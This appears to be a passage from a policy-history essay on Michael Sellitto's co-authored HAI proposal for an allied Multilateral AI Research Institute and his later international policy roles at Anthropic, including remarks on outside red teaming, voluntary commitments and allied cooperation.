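In May 2022, a month before he left for Anthropic, Sellitto co-wrote a proposal for a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI), a laboratory in the United States that the American government and its allies would jointly fund and govern. It appears to be the only policy paper he co-wrote at HAI. He was the third of eight authors, after Daniel Zhang and Christie Lawrence, and the others included Wald, Ho and Grotto. The paper does not list individual contributions.

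### A laboratory for allied countries

The idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created. In its final report of March 2021, the commission urged the United States to set up such an institute with key allies, and asked Congress to authorize and fund it under the NSF's lead. Lawrence had worked on the recommendation as a member of the commission's staff. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission, and Eric Horvitz, who served on it, belonged to HAI's first advisory council. HAI's paper *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, added the details of what the institute would do, who would pay for it and how its members would run it.

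The paper's main reason for pooling research was cost. AI research needs expensive computing, varied data and scarce specialists, and countries that share them can avoid paying for the same things twice. The paper cited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose Large Hadron Collider cost an estimated $4.75 billion, though it described MAIRI as likely to be far smaller. Data was a better reason to work across borders specifically, because a medical system that learns from patients in one country may work badly for patients elsewhere.

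Bureaucracy was another reason for MAIRI. Dozens of American agencies fund research, and the commission had found that allies often did not know which one to approach about AI. Even willing partners then had to settle who would own the results and which data they could share. MAIRI's members would agree on default terms once, at the start, so each new project could begin sooner.

The evidence that international research is better was weaker. Zhang and colleagues cited a study in which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined papers from 2010 to 2019. International teams produced a higher share of highly cited research, and teams from four or more countries had the highest share. But strong researchers find it easier to attract foreign partners, and a paper with authors in many countries has more colleagues who may cite it. So although the study shows that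 good research is often international, it does not show that a new institute would improve research.

The authors also wanted democracies to prove that AI built around privacy and accountability could be as powerful and profitable as AI built without them, and to agree on norms before authoritarian governments set their own.

MAIRI would have had a permanent laboratory at an American university, where staff would work on basic research, practical applications and the governance of AI. Visitors could come for workshops or short residencies, which would suit researchers who couldn't leave their jobs for long. The laboratory would rent computing power at first and perhaps build its own machines later, much as HAI's blueprint had recommended for the National Research Cloud. The proposal did not name a host university. Stanford would have been a strong candidate because it already ran a national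 laboratory for the Department of Energy. HAI therefore had a possible stake in this proposal too.

### Paying for it and running it

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways that the US government already supports research institutions.

| Model | Example | Money | Main drawback for MAIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF cooperative agreement | National AI Research Institutes | Up to $4 million a year each, for five years | Small budgets |
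| Federally funded research center | SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford | $1.73 billion over five years | Slow to set up, and hard to open to foreign researchers |
| Joint endowment | US–Israel Binational Science Foundation | Income from a fund that has not grown through new contributions since 1984 | Little government control, and income that can fall behind costs |

The paper recommended a cooperative agreement, a form of award that gives the NSF a bigger role than an ordinary grant does. The NSF could set deadlines and monitor the work, while the host university kept its freedom to hire and to choose projects. Foreign governments could contribute money, staff or equipment. The main advantage was speed, since the NSF had announced 18 National AI Research Institutes in 2020 and 2021 and most were already running. A federally funded center would have to follow the government's purchasing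 rules and might hold sensitive federal data that foreign researchers could not see. The paper suggested that MAIRI could become such a center later, once it was well established.

This choice weakened their argument about scale. SLAC received about $346 million a year, while one of the NSF's AI institutes could receive at most $4 million a year. At that maximum, MAIRI would have needed over six years to cover the estimated $25 million cost of training AlphaGo Zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that small awards could limit an institute's impact. They expected members' contributions to add to the NSF's money but gave no total budget, so it is hard to judge whether MAIRI could have done anything its members could not do alone.

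Member governments would sit on a governing body that set the strategy, chose broad research priorities and decided whether to admit new members. To keep governments from steering the results, an independent academic committee would choose individual projects through open competition, and the governing body could not approve or reject them. Members would pay according to their means.

Zhang and colleagues described this as joint governance, but the United States would have more control than its allies. It would host the institute, pay to start it, choose the first partners and, at least initially, appoint the chair. Allies would negotiate the founding agreement and have a say in research priorities.

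### Why only "like-minded" countries?

MAIRI would admit only governments that shared its founders' interests and values. The proposal listed Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom as countries with which the United States already worked closely, but did not recommend them as members.

There are good practical reasons for this limit. Countries with similar laws can agree more easily on privacy, intellectual property and data handling, and a small group can finish negotiating sooner. The limit also lowers the risk that a member would use shared research for surveillance or censorship. Zhang and colleagues wanted to choose founding members for their commitment to the institute. They argued that picking partners to suit particular projects could lead the United States to overlook countries that lacked expertise in one use of AI but shared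 the institute's aims and would commit to it.

But two of the authors' arguments count against such a narrow group. They wanted health data that represented the whole world, but all nine countries are rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The citation study covered research from Brazil, China and India as well as from American allies, so it supports international research in general and provides little evidence about a group of democracies in particular. India was a particularly odd omission because it already had a joint research endowment with the United States, which the authors discussed as a possible model.

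The authors thought that developing international norms for AI would be one of MAIRI's most important contributions, but norms are a harder problem. An agreement among allies might spread if it worked well, but it would not bind China, and a missing signature matters most for the most dangerous uses of AI. Limiting membership to allies makes more sense for sensitive projects than for basic research, which scientists usually publish anyway. The authors left some room to relax this limit later by letting members vote to expand or work with outsiders.

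### What happened to the proposal

The United States does not appear to have set up the institute, and it is unclear how far the idea got in Congress.

In February 2022 a forum of officials from seven governments, including Singapore's, met outside experts to discuss shared AI projects. Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground* recommended starting with climate monitoring and technologies that protect privacy. Separate projects like these need no new building or permanent staff, but they lack MAIRI's main practical advantage, a standing agreement on data and ownership.

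By 2026 the main American-led effort with allies was Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of the minerals, chips and computing power that AI requires. It had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Brookings also described rapidly growing doubts about American trustworthiness, which would make it harder now than in 2022 to persuade allies to support a laboratory on American soil.

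Some of the discussion has moved to cooperation without the United States. In the introduction to a podcast interview, Reed describes a plan by the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht for allied democracies to build their own leading AI models for about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. MAIRI was a proposal for academic research, made when a few million dollars a year could still seem a reasonable start.

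### Sellitto's jobs at Anthropic

Sellitto joined Anthropic as head of geopolitics and security. According to a biography for a Singapore conference in December 2023, he examined how AI affected national competitiveness, international relations and international security. By November 2024 he was head of global affairs, according to the Paris Peace Forum. The Milken Institute, whose speakers supply their own biographies, listed him as head of international policy in 2026. The date of that change is unclear because a news agency still used his previous title in May 2026. The titles suggest he moved from studying governments toward dealing with them on the company's behalf.

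He is also on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, according to CNAS. Leading AI developers founded the forum to share safety research and agree on good practice.

On August 4, 2026, Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*) and put him in charge of policy, international engagement and government relations worldwide. Sellitto works in these areas, so he presumably now reports to Cuéllar or to someone under him. Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* reported the same month that the company's previous general counsel was moving to a role coordinating with foreign governments. Sellitto is therefore one of several senior people doing this work, and the company's international positions cannot simply be treated as his.

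Anthropic has other connections to HAI. Cuéllar is a senior fellow at HAI and co-led the *Government by Algorithm* study that Sellitto publicized in 2020. Deep Ganguli, HAI's former research director, joined Anthropic before Sellitto did. Jack Clark, who came from OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, helped lead the AI Index from outside Stanford. If HAI's ideas reached Anthropic, Sellitto was only one of the people who could have brought them.

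### What carried over

Sellitto has made no known public statement connecting his work at Anthropic with his work at HAI. His biographies list the two jobs one after the other. The case for continuity therefore depends on whether the same concerns appear in both jobs, and whether his time at HAI explains them better than his earlier career or Anthropic's interests do.

His clearest statement since 2022 is about outside testing. In August 2023, hackers at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas deliberately tried to make AI models from several companies, including Anthropic, misbehave, a practice called red teaming. *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* (Groll, 2023) quotes Sellitto as saying, "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale." He argued that Anthropic's large evaluation team still needed people with different backgrounds to try things from other angles.

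HAI had a related concern, arguing in its blueprint for the research cloud that more computing power would let independent researchers look for problems in AI. But red teaming came to AI from cybersecurity, Sellitto's field at the White House. He also spoke as a cybersecurity veteran to Chatterjee (2023), in *Hackers in Vegas take on AI*, saying that governments had once disapproved of hacker conferences but now took a significant part in them. Anthropic had just taken the same position in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), where it welcomed the White House commitments of that July, which called for both company staff and outsiders to test the security of AI systems. Sellitto's earlier career and new job explain these remarks without reference to HAI.

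The testing also gave outsiders less independence than HAI's cloud would have. Researchers with public computing time can choose what to study, but a company that invites testers decides which models they see and for how long. By 2026 Anthropic had gone further and was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*. This access is much deeper than an academic could get from a supercomputer, but Anthropic grants it and can set its terms.

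Voluntary commitments match more closely what Sellitto said at HAI. In 2021 he wanted academics and policymakers to turn vague AI principles into detailed practice, and hoped that early agreement on risks could avoid clumsy regulation. In November 2024 he took part in a Paris Peace Forum session assessing how well companies had kept their voluntary promises. No record of his remarks has been published, so we can't tell whether he still expected as much from such agreements. His seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board fits the same outlook, but a company would expect its head of global affairs to join such sessions and sit on such boards.

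Anthropic's own position gives law a larger role. The company uses one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and keeps a separate voluntary policy that can go beyond what the law requires. This position has drawn an objection similar to one Sellitto raised in 2021, when he warned that regulation tends to favor big incumbents. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it used fear of AI to win rules that only it could easily follow. The charge would fit a costly license required of every developer, but not a requirement that applies only to the largest developers, which would burden Anthropic and spare start-ups.

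Anthropic plans to teach policymakers about AI, as HAI did in its boot camps, though Sellitto has no documented role in either program. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to brief candidates from both parties before the 2028 presidential election. It wants them to understand the technology and "the case for governing it well." HAI's boot camps also combined explanation with advocacy, and Stanford had its own interest in research funding, but unlike Anthropic, it did not sell the product it was explaining.

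The campaign for public computing power has the weakest connection to Sellitto's later work. Anthropic was one of the companies that joined the NAIRR pilot in 2024, which suggests support for the idea, but he is not known to have commented on the NAIRR since leaving HAI. In October 2026 Anthropic also committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

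In South Korea, Anthropic has offered Claude to up to 60 researchers in a university consortium to study subjects including safety and evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*. This gives them access to a private model, which a public cloud would not. But it does little to reduce the dependence on companies that Sellitto described in 2021, since a company still provides the means to do the research.

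Cooperation among allies is the theme that recurs most often. Anthropic (2025) set up a national security advisory council to help the United States and "closely allied democracies" keep a technological advantage. Cuéllar said when he was appointed that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances. The company has signed memorandums on AI safety with the governments of Australia and, as Anthropic (2026) announced, South Korea. Both countries were on the white paper's list of close partners. Singapore has also signed a memorandum with the company but was not on that list.

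In May 2026 Sellitto met Masaaki Taira, who leads the cybersecurity work of Japan's governing party, to discuss Claude Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had made available to only a limited number of organizations. Sellitto said the company hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyberattacks, according to Taira's account in Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*. The meeting resembles his work negotiating cybersecurity partnerships at the National Security Council much more than it resembles MAIRI, though his diplomatic career may well explain his interest in MAIRI too. MAIRI's members would have shared control of a public institution, whereas the governments working with Anthropic are now making separate agreements with a company they do not control.

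The debate over pacing AI, or deliberately slowing its development, has no clear precedent in Sellitto's HAI work. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signers. It is unclear whether Sellitto signed. CNAS lists an item called "Pacing AI without Washington" as his, and the title suggests that it discusses what companies or other governments could do on their own. But CNAS also credits him with two news stories that only quote him, so he may not have written this item either, and its title alone doesn't establish his views.

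In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who was ahead, as Quartz (2026) reported. It conceded that a wider slowdown would probably need something like the Cold War's nuclear treaties, and that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, according to SiliconANGLE. The nearest thing to such a treaty in Sellitto's career is the framework for stability in cyberspace that he promoted at the White House. MAIRI was meant to speed up research among countries that already trusted one another, but a slowdown would also need the agreement of countries that don't trust one another.
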